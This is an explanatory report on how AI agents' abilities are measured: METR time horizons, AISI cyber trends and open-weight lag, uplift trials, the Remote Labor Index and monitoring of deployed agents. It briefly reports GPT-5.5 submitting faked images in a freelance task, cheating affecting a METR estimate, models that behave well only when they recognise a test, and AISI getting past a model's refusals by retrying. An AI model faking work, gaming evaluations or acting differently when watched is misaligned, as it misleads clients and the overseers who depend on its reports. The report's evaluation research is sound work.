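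A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. The difference is not evidence that progress has slowed, because the two figures are based on different tasks and models. Version 1.1 had already shown that changing the tasks alone can move the estimate by 20 days or more. METR would have to fit both periods with the same tasks to find out whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

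### Projecting a horizon forward

If the trend continues, then

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months / doubling time)

If an agent has a horizon of 4 hours today, its successor a year from now would have a horizon of about 13 hours at the old doubling time of seven months, or about 40 hours at a doubling time of 3.6 months. After two years, the horizons would be roughly 43 hours and more than 400 hours (about ten working weeks), respectively.

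The past data don't settle which curve to extend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the results of version 1.1. All four fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. METR has explained that it doesn't fit one of the alternatives, an S-shaped curve that levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it gives weaker support for being confident that none exists.

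A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a trend from its latest point. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. By November, METR's figure of up to 27 hours was close to her original forecast. The tasks had changed in the meantime, so this is only a rough check, but a large upward revision in March would have made the forecast less accurate.

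### Do other tasks show the same pace?

UK AISI applies the method to its own cybersecurity tasks and usually reports the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. It first estimated that these horizons were doubling about every 8 months, then revised this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Later results suggested an even faster pace. The horizons and their growth rate both depend on the token budget, so AISI's horizons aren't directly comparable with METR's.

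*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and also finds a similar pace, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). But the horizons are far longer than METR's. GPT-4's is 24 minutes on WeirdML and about 3.5 minutes on METR's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6's is 38 hours on WeirdML and 12 hours on METR's. Because these horizons differ by a factor of three to seven, quoting one without naming the set of tasks could be misleading.

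METR also found exponential growth in horizons in several other fields, though at different levels. A critic writing in Transformer objects that this isn't independent confirmation. The people who labelled the tasks guessed many of the human times, the tasks were just as artificial, and AI companies train their models heavily on all of these benchmarks. If the benchmarks share the same errors, agreement between them proves little. The objection applies less to UK AISI's results, because its cyber tasks are private and developers can't train on them directly. But they can still train on similar tasks, and a program can check whether an attack worked as easily as it can check a repair.

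Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures of ability and found it in three, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Companies' focus on these subjects may explain part of the recent speed. They have concentrated on them partly because a program can check the answers automatically and so supply the reward signal for reinforcement learning, the training method behind recent gains. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, but it had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models and might have missed a change. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

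### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's logistic curve assumes that doubling a task's length makes it harder for agents by the same amount, whether the task grows from 2 to 4 minutes or from 2 to 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and re-analyses the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks using splines, flexible curves that let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans.

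Difficulty rose steadily with task length over most of the range, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. An agent that can do the three-minute tasks can therefore do many of the half-hour ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

A flexible curve will always follow the data more closely than a stiff one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested whether theirs also predicted better. They sorted related tasks into 79 families and divided the families into five groups. They fitted the curves on four groups, predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. Both of their models did better on average than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of prediction error. Much of the improvement came from agents with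 horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range in which METR places GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For some of these agents, the new horizon fell outside METR's 95% interval. The correction therefore matters more for older models, and for doubling times that start with them, than for the latest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score, similar to a benchmark index and not converted into hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on these tasks, while the hours on its axis are a less exact measure of that ability.

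The time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI better in some domains than in others. The connection is strong overall on METR's software tasks, but METR found only a weak one on video-understanding tasks and warned that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite another 2026 study that found human time a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

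Their analysis takes METR's human times as correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the times themselves. METR treats each time as exact, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. METR also leaves out failed human attempts. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than six hours, so a mean based only on successes is too short. Accounting for these failures lengthened the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the times were consistently wrong by as much as one skilled person differs from another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

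The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike multiplies every horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, this shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which only METR's unpublished data could rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, so METR would be underestimating the newest models most, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. METR itself thinks its task times are generally too long, at least compared with those of an expert who already knows the project. If this affects short and long tasks equally, it would not change the doubling time.

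### Too few long tasks

A horizon can't be estimated without failures, and in version 1.1 METR soon had few tasks left that the best agents failed.

Long tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $480,000, and tasks that both people fail would still have no completion time. METR had therefore measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the other 26. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the times in the whole set are estimates. Estimates are thus more common among the long tasks, which matter most for current models.

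Adding long tasks does reduce the uncertainty. The top of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate in the first version and 2.3 times in version 1.1. But the uncertainty grew again as models improved. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this result can't distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model about four months behind it on the trend or one about nine months ahead. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, said she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

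In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating.

Technical choices also matter more when there are so few failures to work with. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026). A mistake like this alters the estimated doubling time because it affects the newest models most.

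The November 2026 tasks extend the range, but they don't solve the problem of timing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR can tell strong agents apart again because it has tasks that some of them fail, but whether those tasks take a person 20 hours or 40 is much less certain. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relation between human time and difficulty might change again beyond the present limit of about 30 hours. Difficulty could level off again, in which case agents would move through that range quickly, or it could rise steeply, and a straight-line fit would not show either change.

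### Work that needs judgement

The measurements described so far use tasks that a program can score, but code can pass every automatic test and still be work that a colleague would reject. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and a later METR study found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

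For the November 2026 update, METR added open-ended tasks from AI research. One task was to design a new evaluation that METR's researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But models improved on the design task. According to Faisal, METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

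These results can't go on the same chart because METR has only a few such tasks, people grade them, and a grade of "borderline" can't be converted into hours. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and "especially to quantify". The time horizon therefore covers the part of AI research that is easiest to check, and nobody has yet measured a doubling time for the rest.

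Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar result from Epoch AI, which gave six models tasks that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks that employees give them. From these data, he calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that the horizons METR's chart would suggest for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, which implies roughly 9 and 6 hours.

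The direction of this gap is credible, because OpenAI itself says that its models do less well on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. The size of the gap is much less certain. Naam converted the hours for the METR side from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements, so they carry the errors of both methods. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete as written. METR tries to remove such tasks, but they remain in ordinary work. If a fifth of employees' requests of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. An agent that made occasional mistakes would then fall below 80% even on the shortest requests, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero.

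METR already states in its guidance that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its horizons don't describe what an experienced employee does in a day. Naam's figures are evidence against people who assume they do, including some forecasters, more than against the measurements. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, a doubling time of 3.6 months on checkable tasks would overstate how fast agents are improving at ordinary work, though four months of data from one company are too little to tell.

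## What can a capability trend tell us about coming impacts?

Governments track what agents can do so that they can prepare for what comes next. If a trend shows that agents will soon break into company networks unaided, defenders can start repairing those networks now. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 the best models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and that in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually take an expert with ten years' experience. A labour ministry would similarly benefit from knowing which kinds of work agents will do next. AISI's *AI and the future of work*, which describes a trial of office tasks, lists anticipating disruption as one aim of such research.

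A trend in time horizons can be turned into a date:

months until a threshold = doubling time × log2(threshold horizon / present horizon)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agents can carry out attacks that would take an expert 10 hours, and that a government expects serious trouble when they can carry out 40-hour attacks. That threshold is two doublings away. Agents would reach it in about nine months at AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, or in 16 months at AISI's earlier estimate of eight months.

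If the present horizon is 5 hours instead of 10, reaching the threshold takes one more doubling, which delays the forecast date by less than five months. A horizon with a very wide error bar can therefore still be useful for planning. The least well-supported number in the calculation is the 40-hour threshold, because nobody has established how long a horizon agents need before attacks become common or jobs disappear.

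### From a test score to an effect on society

A forecaster who predicts impacts from a capability trend has to make three assumptions, any of which can be wrong: that agents with high scores also do well at real work, that people will use them for it, and that this use will change something people care about.

| Inference | What can break it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| From test score to real work | Tests are tidier than work, and companies train models on similar tasks | Uplift studies and trials on paid projects |
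| From real work to adoption | Cost, legal liability, habit, and the effort of checking what the agent did | Surveys and usage data |
| From adoption to effect on society | Saved time goes to other things, workers change roles, defenders respond | Statistics on jobs, output and crime |

Predicting attacks on computer networks takes fewer of these assumptions than predicting changes in the labour market. A criminal group doesn't have to reorganise an office around its agent, and one success in many attempts may be enough. Access may be the main obstacle, since the developer of a closed model can monitor and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without such controls. Defenders therefore want to know how long it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones.

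### How long before open-weight models catch up?

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches and counting the months between the two release dates.

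| Open-weight model | Match on 70 short cyber tasks | Match on The Last Ones, a simulated company network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (4 months older) | Claude Opus 4.5 (just under 7 months older) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months older) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7 months older) |

The range of 4 to 7 months applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI capped the short tasks at 2.5 million tokens, which might have hidden differences between models, but the matches stayed the same when it raised the cap to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they contain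 no active defenders.

AISI calls the interval preparation time. While only closed models have an ability, defenders can use those models to search their own systems for weaknesses that attackers will soon be able to find. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and to use AI in their defences. A government could also decide which public systems to repair first, warn the companies that supply them, and disconnect old equipment that nobody can repair in time. Four months is enough to update a web server, but not to replace a water company's control systems. The government also needs part of that time to test the closed model and decide what to do.

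The interval is a deadline because nobody can recall an open-weight release. Users can remove the safeguards and share copies. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by trying again. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, so many more people can afford to use an ability once it reaches them. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

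A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. If horizons double every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed model has a horizon 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open-weight one. If they double every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that its horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. So the lag could have shrunk just because closed models were improving faster, even if open-weight models got no closer in ability.

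AISI warned that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models of April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps it had seen. If the lag had stayed at 4 to 7 months, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that the British and American institutes tested together, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. That comparison uses different tests, so it can't show whether the lag has grown since July, but it gives no sign that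 the lag is still shrinking. Extending the earlier fall from 6–10 months to 4–7 would have predicted an even shorter lag.

### How uplift studies work

Tests of agents working alone don't show how much AI helps a person, which is what uplift studies measure. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI asked for comments on the first public draft of its guidance for such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), also known as SP 2400-801. The comment period runs until 22 February 2027. (SI is short for super intelligence.)

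In the standard design, researchers assign people at random to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results:

uplift = average result with AI − average result without AI

Without random assignment, comparing teams that use AI with teams that don't can mislead. If the best programmers are the first to adopt AI, their teams will look more productive even if the AI doesn't help. The comparison group also needs its usual tools, because an AI system looks far more useful when compared with having no tools than when compared with a search engine.

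The participants also have to suit the question. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that AISI commissioned to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges. Expert hackers would have been unsuitable because they may already know what they could learn from the model.

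Small trials can easily miss a real effect. Suppose 160 people each attempt one task, half of them with AI, and about half of all attempts succeed. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 22 percentage points in success rates, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of 10 points. A 10-point rise in successful attacks would matter a great deal, yet the researchers would probably report no significant difference. In a safety study, a reader might take that as evidence that the model is harmless.

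### AISI's pilot trial of office work

AISI applied this design to ordinary work in a pilot study published in February 2026. It recruited 500 people online and gave half the groups a language model released in early 2025. AISI based the four tasks on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, which divides work into general activities such as planning or interpreting information. From each of O*NET's four categories, AISI picked the activity that appears in the most occupations and wrote a task for it that needed no specialist knowledge. An automated grader scored the answers, and people checked a sample.

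| Activity | Quality | Time | Points per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | +22% | not significant | not significant |
| Drafting and specifying equipment | +23% | not significant | not significant |
| Planning and prioritising work | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Interpreting information for others | not significant | −42% | +102% |
| All four together | +25% | not significant | +61% |

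AI may have had an effect even where the result is "not significant". Points per minute is quality divided by time, so each of the three figures can be estimated from the other two. If people with AI scored 25% more points and 61% more points per minute, they must have taken roughly 22% less time (1.25 / 1.61 = 0.78). That time saving was probably in the data but varied too much between people to be statistically significant. By the same reasoning, quality on the interpretation task rose by about 17%. If each person did one task, each group in a comparison had only about 60 people, and AISI calls the results preliminary.

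Points per minute is also a questionable measure of productivity. It treats 10 points in five minutes as equal to 20 points in ten, so someone who hands in a poor answer quickly can outscore someone who does the job properly, even when the employer needs one good report.

AISI suggests that AI helped least with planning because that task asked for open-ended proposals, while the others had more definite answers. This fits METR's newer tasks, where agents do best when a program can check the result. But the human and automated graders also agreed least on the planning task, and noisier grades make an effect harder to detect.

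The four activities occur in all 412 occupational groups in the UK, but that doesn't show how much of each worker's time they take. Suppose an analyst spends 20% of her week interpreting information for others. If AI saves her 42% of that time, it frees about 8% of her week. If a quarter of analysts use AI this way, the average saving across the profession is about 2%. A large saving on one task can therefore be a small saving across an occupation, and AISI says it can't yet tell whether the gains would be substantial for whole occupations. It now plans to test agents on the same tasks with little human help.

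### METR's trials with programmers

In METR's first trial of AI's effect on programmers, which ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. As Bizz Buzz reports, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

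METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these new numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helps. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to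 work without AI.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take five hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them. Using AI on all ten would save 10 of 50 hours, or 20%. If he withholds three of those four tasks from the trial, it covers only seven tasks, and the measured saving is 2.5 of 35 hours, or about 7%. Random assignment can't correct this because it only balances the tasks he submits.

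Working with agents makes time harder to measure. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Some also chose different tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation. If nobody would have done a task without AI, the time AI saves on it overstates the benefit.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analysed the data and found speedups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, which may help explain why METR's overall estimate was only about 6%. The re-analysis also estimated an overall speedup of 20% under assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, to test how much of the speedup selection might hide. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much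 more.

All the alternatives have some of these problems. METR could pay more for shorter, more intensive trials. It could also give everyone fixed tasks, which would prevent developers from choosing their own but make the work less realistic. Having each developer use AI for everything or nothing would stop people from withholding individual tasks, but even more enthusiasts would decline to take part. Surveys are cheaper, and in May METR (2026) used one to ask separately about gains in speed and gains in the value of the work. METR warns that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities, and developers in 2025 wrongly expected a 24% time saving.

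### Can agents do paid work from start to finish?

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can complete a freelance job without human help. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale. It contains 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth about $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the agent's work was at least as good.

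The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. American export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects. If it had failed the remaining 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

The scaffold had improved along with the models. It now included a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more. The rise from 2.5% to 16.1% therefore fairly measures what agents could deliver at the two dates, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the models themselves had improved.

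The index also shows how poorly a time horizon can transfer to other work. Half of its projects took the professional less than 11.5 hours. METR had put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Applying that figure to freelance work would suggest that the model could complete roughly half the projects, but it completed about 4%. Projects that took people longer were not reliably harder for agents, 新智元 reports. An agent may fail at a two-hour animation because it can't judge how the result looks, and more time wouldn't help.

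Other tests of professional work give much higher scores. On *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard run by the company Mercor, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models earned 65% of the available marks on Epoch AI's own work, although no model met the standard for an employee. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes a similar disagreement between an OpenAI benchmark and the Remote Labor Index, and attributes such differences to the content and context of the tasks. Freelance projects include a lot of 3D design and video, while consultants mostly produce documents.

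Scoring matters as well. Suppose a client will accept a project only if it meets all 20 of her requirements, and that an agent meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average marks | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

An agent can therefore earn most of the marks for years while having almost no projects accepted. A small further improvement can then get most of its projects accepted. Real requirements are not independent, so the change would be less abrupt, but the same effect helps explain how a model can earn 65% of the marks at Epoch AI without doing any employee's job.

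Human reviewers make such tests slow and expensive, but automated reviewers are not yet good enough to replace them. The Center for AI Safety tried a judge model calibrated on older agents. The judge ranked newer agents roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. If nobody had compared the judge's scores with human reviewers' scores, the trend would have looked far steeper than it was.

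### From useful work to jobs

Many people now use AI at work without much visible effect on employment. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports a Gallup poll from February 2026 in which half of American employees had used AI at least a few times in the past year. In the same month, AI News (2026) described a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90% of their firms reported no measurable change in headcount from AI over three years.

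AI may also save workers time without increasing their firm's output. An evaluation by the UK's Department for Business and Trade found that Microsoft's Copilot assistant saved the department's staff a little time, mostly on writing, but found no evidence that this had made them more productive. Staff did some tasks with Copilot that they would otherwise have skipped.

In a business survey by S&P Global, the share of firms saying AI had reduced their workforce over the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share saying it had increased it. The previous survey had found a neutral or slightly positive balance. These figures count firms, not jobs. Demand can also move between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects as demand for freelance services shifted. Clark (2026), in *Import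 AI 464*, frames the question as whether AI's abilities grow faster than the range of things at which people keep a comparative advantage, a range that no capability trend measures.

### How well have past forecasts done?

AISI first estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, which was too slow. At that rate the horizon grows eightfold in two years, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold. A government that had planned around the first estimate would have prepared far too late.

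The developers in METR's first trial made the opposite mistake and overestimated AI tools. They were experts at their own work and had seen how capable the tools were, but they expected to save time and were slowed down instead. Using a 12-hour time horizon on software tasks to predict success at freelance work would also have been too optimistic, by a factor of more than ten.

So the forecast of ability was too low, while the forecasts of usefulness were too high. These few cases can't establish a rule, and there seems to be an exception, since Ajeya Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 looks about right. But the pattern is plausible because a forecast of ability extrapolates results from one kind of test, whereas a forecast of usefulness also has to account for everything the test leaves out.

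In February, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave AI models several of his own tasks. They failed them all, and he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade. Eight months later, the best models earned 65% of the marks on Epoch AI's larger set of tasks. That looks like fast progress towards his forecast, although partial marks on other tasks don't show whether it has come true.

The Remote Labor Index now tempts people to extrapolate from very little. Three ways of extending the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% by another eight months give very different answers:

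| Assumption | Automation rate after eight more months |
|---|---|
| Same number of percentage points | 30% |
| Same increase in the log-odds | 59% |
| Same multiplication | 104%, which is impossible |

The log-odds version is the most sensible of the three because it can't exceed 100%, but it still assumes that the next eight months will bring another new scaffold and another budget increase.

### Do the trends overstate the impact or run ahead of it?

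Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than AI's effect on the economy. Evaluators often design benchmarks to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. All three reasons suggest that a trend on easily graded tasks overstates what agents can do at work. The results on freelance projects and Epoch AI's own tasks support this view, as does Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with company data.

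The opposing view is that evidence about impact is always out of date. AISI's pilot appeared in February 2026 but tested a model from early 2025. The executives' survey covered three years, and for most of that time agents could do very little by themselves. METR's second trial lost the developers and tasks that probably gained most from AI. If clients accept only finished work, progress can also stay hidden until agents are nearly good enough to produce it. Windfall Trust describes a theory that automation will come later but faster than people expect, and the 20-requirement example shows one way that could happen.

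Both views can be true, because one is about the present and the other about the future. A 12-hour horizon was a poor guide to how much freelance work Opus 4.6 could do, but the highest automation rate nearly quadrupled in the months that followed. The disagreement is about whether ability on checkable tasks eventually carries over to other work. If it does, the trend gives early warning and only the delay is unknown. If companies are mainly improving what they can grade automatically, the gap between checkable tasks and other work could persist for years. Repeated tests on the same real work would help show which is happening, provided evaluators keep the scaffold and budget fixed or report how much of the gain came from each.

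Until then, the case for acting on a trend is stronger for cyberattacks than for employment. Whether an attack worked can be checked, attackers can choose the tasks that agents do best, and defenders who prepare too early lose little because most security fixes are worth making anyway. But a ministry that retrains workers for the wrong jobs wastes their time and its own money. It has more reason to wait for evidence that agents are completing whole projects in an occupation, and meanwhile to use the capability trend to decide which occupations to watch.

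## What does watching agents in real use add to tests?

A test result describes one version of an agent on one set of tasks. After release, the developer may update the model, and users may give the agent new tools or ask it for things no evaluator thought of. Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples has a refund agent that did well in every test. A month later, the shop lets it pay into bank accounts as well as cards. Customers have learned that it gives in if they complain twice, and the payment company has changed the format of its records. The old score is still accurate, but only for the agent as it was before these changes.

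Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for example, used to ask the user to approve each action by default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans began in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the actions instead (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The same model can now work for longer before a person looks at what it has done. A test of the model alone would not show this, which is one reason the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 widely used agents, describes such tests as insufficient.

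Watching real use also helps with evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test sees fewer signs of one when it handles a real customer's refund. But it might notice that someone is monitoring it and behave well for that reason.

### What there is to monitor

Monitoring can cover whether an agent works, whether it does harm, and what wider effects it has. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. The shop's agent might decide 99% of refunds correctly and still send one customer's bank details to a stranger. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (also known as NIST AI 800-4), divide the field more finely, into six categories. The examples here are invented:

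| Category | What the shop might measure |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of refund requests decided correctly |
| Operational | How often the agent is slow or unavailable |
| Human factors | Whether staff notice its mistakes |
| Security | Attempts to trick it into paying strangers |
| Compliance | Whether its decisions follow consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it wrongly refuses some groups of customers more than others |

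The report came from CAISI, which held three workshops in April and May 2025 with 33 attendees from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a larger consortium. CAISI also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from the workshops and papers by topic. Workshop attendees talked comparatively more about how people and AI systems interact, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected human factors.

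Many of the obstacles they list are practical. Few agreed standards exist for what to measure, and a measure that suits one use often doesn't suit another. Logs may be spread over several systems. Users ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Human reviewers can't keep up when a company adds users quickly. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Often nobody knows the right answer at the time, so evidence of an agent's mistakes arrives late or never.

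This is a useful list of what goes wrong, but it can't show how common each problem is, because it counts statements rather than failures. The evidence also stops in June 2025, before many of today's agents existed.

### A monitoring plan for one agent

A worked example with invented numbers makes some of these obstacles easier to see. Suppose the shop's agent receives 200 refund requests a day. For each request, the shop logs the customer's message, every tool call and its result, the payment method, the final state of the order, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. The version numbers let the shop see which change came just before a rise in failures. The shop replaces names and account numbers with codes and deletes the logs after 90 days.

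The main rate to track is the share of requests the agent decides wrongly. Complaints are a poor measure because a customer who receives too much money has little reason to complain. Staff therefore check 50 randomly chosen requests a day against the shop's rules. In the first few months, they find that the agent gets 2% wrong.

How many checks would it take to notice that this rate had doubled to 4%? In 100 requests, the shop would expect two failures at the old rate and four at the new one, which is hard to tell from chance. If it raised an alarm at five failures, it would notice the doubling only 37% of the time. With 500 requests, it would expect 10 failures or 20, and could raise the alarm at 16:

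chance of a false alarm = P(at least 16 failures in 500, if the rate is 2%) = 4.7%

chance of noticing the doubling = P(at least 16 failures in 500, if the rate is 4%) = 85%

So the shop needs about 500 checked requests, which takes ten days. Meanwhile the agent handles 2,000 requests and makes about 80 mistakes instead of 40. If staff checked every request, they would reach 500 in two and a half days, but they would do four times as much checking each day.

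This calculation assumes that the 2% is known exactly. If the shop also had to estimate the old rate, it would need roughly 1,000 checks before the change and 1,000 after it to have the same chance of noticing the doubling. The calculation also assumes a single comparison. A shop that repeats the comparison every ten days will have one or two false alarms a year. Raising the threshold to 18 failures reduces this to about one every two years, but leaves only a 71% chance of noticing the doubling in the first ten days (and 91% within twenty).

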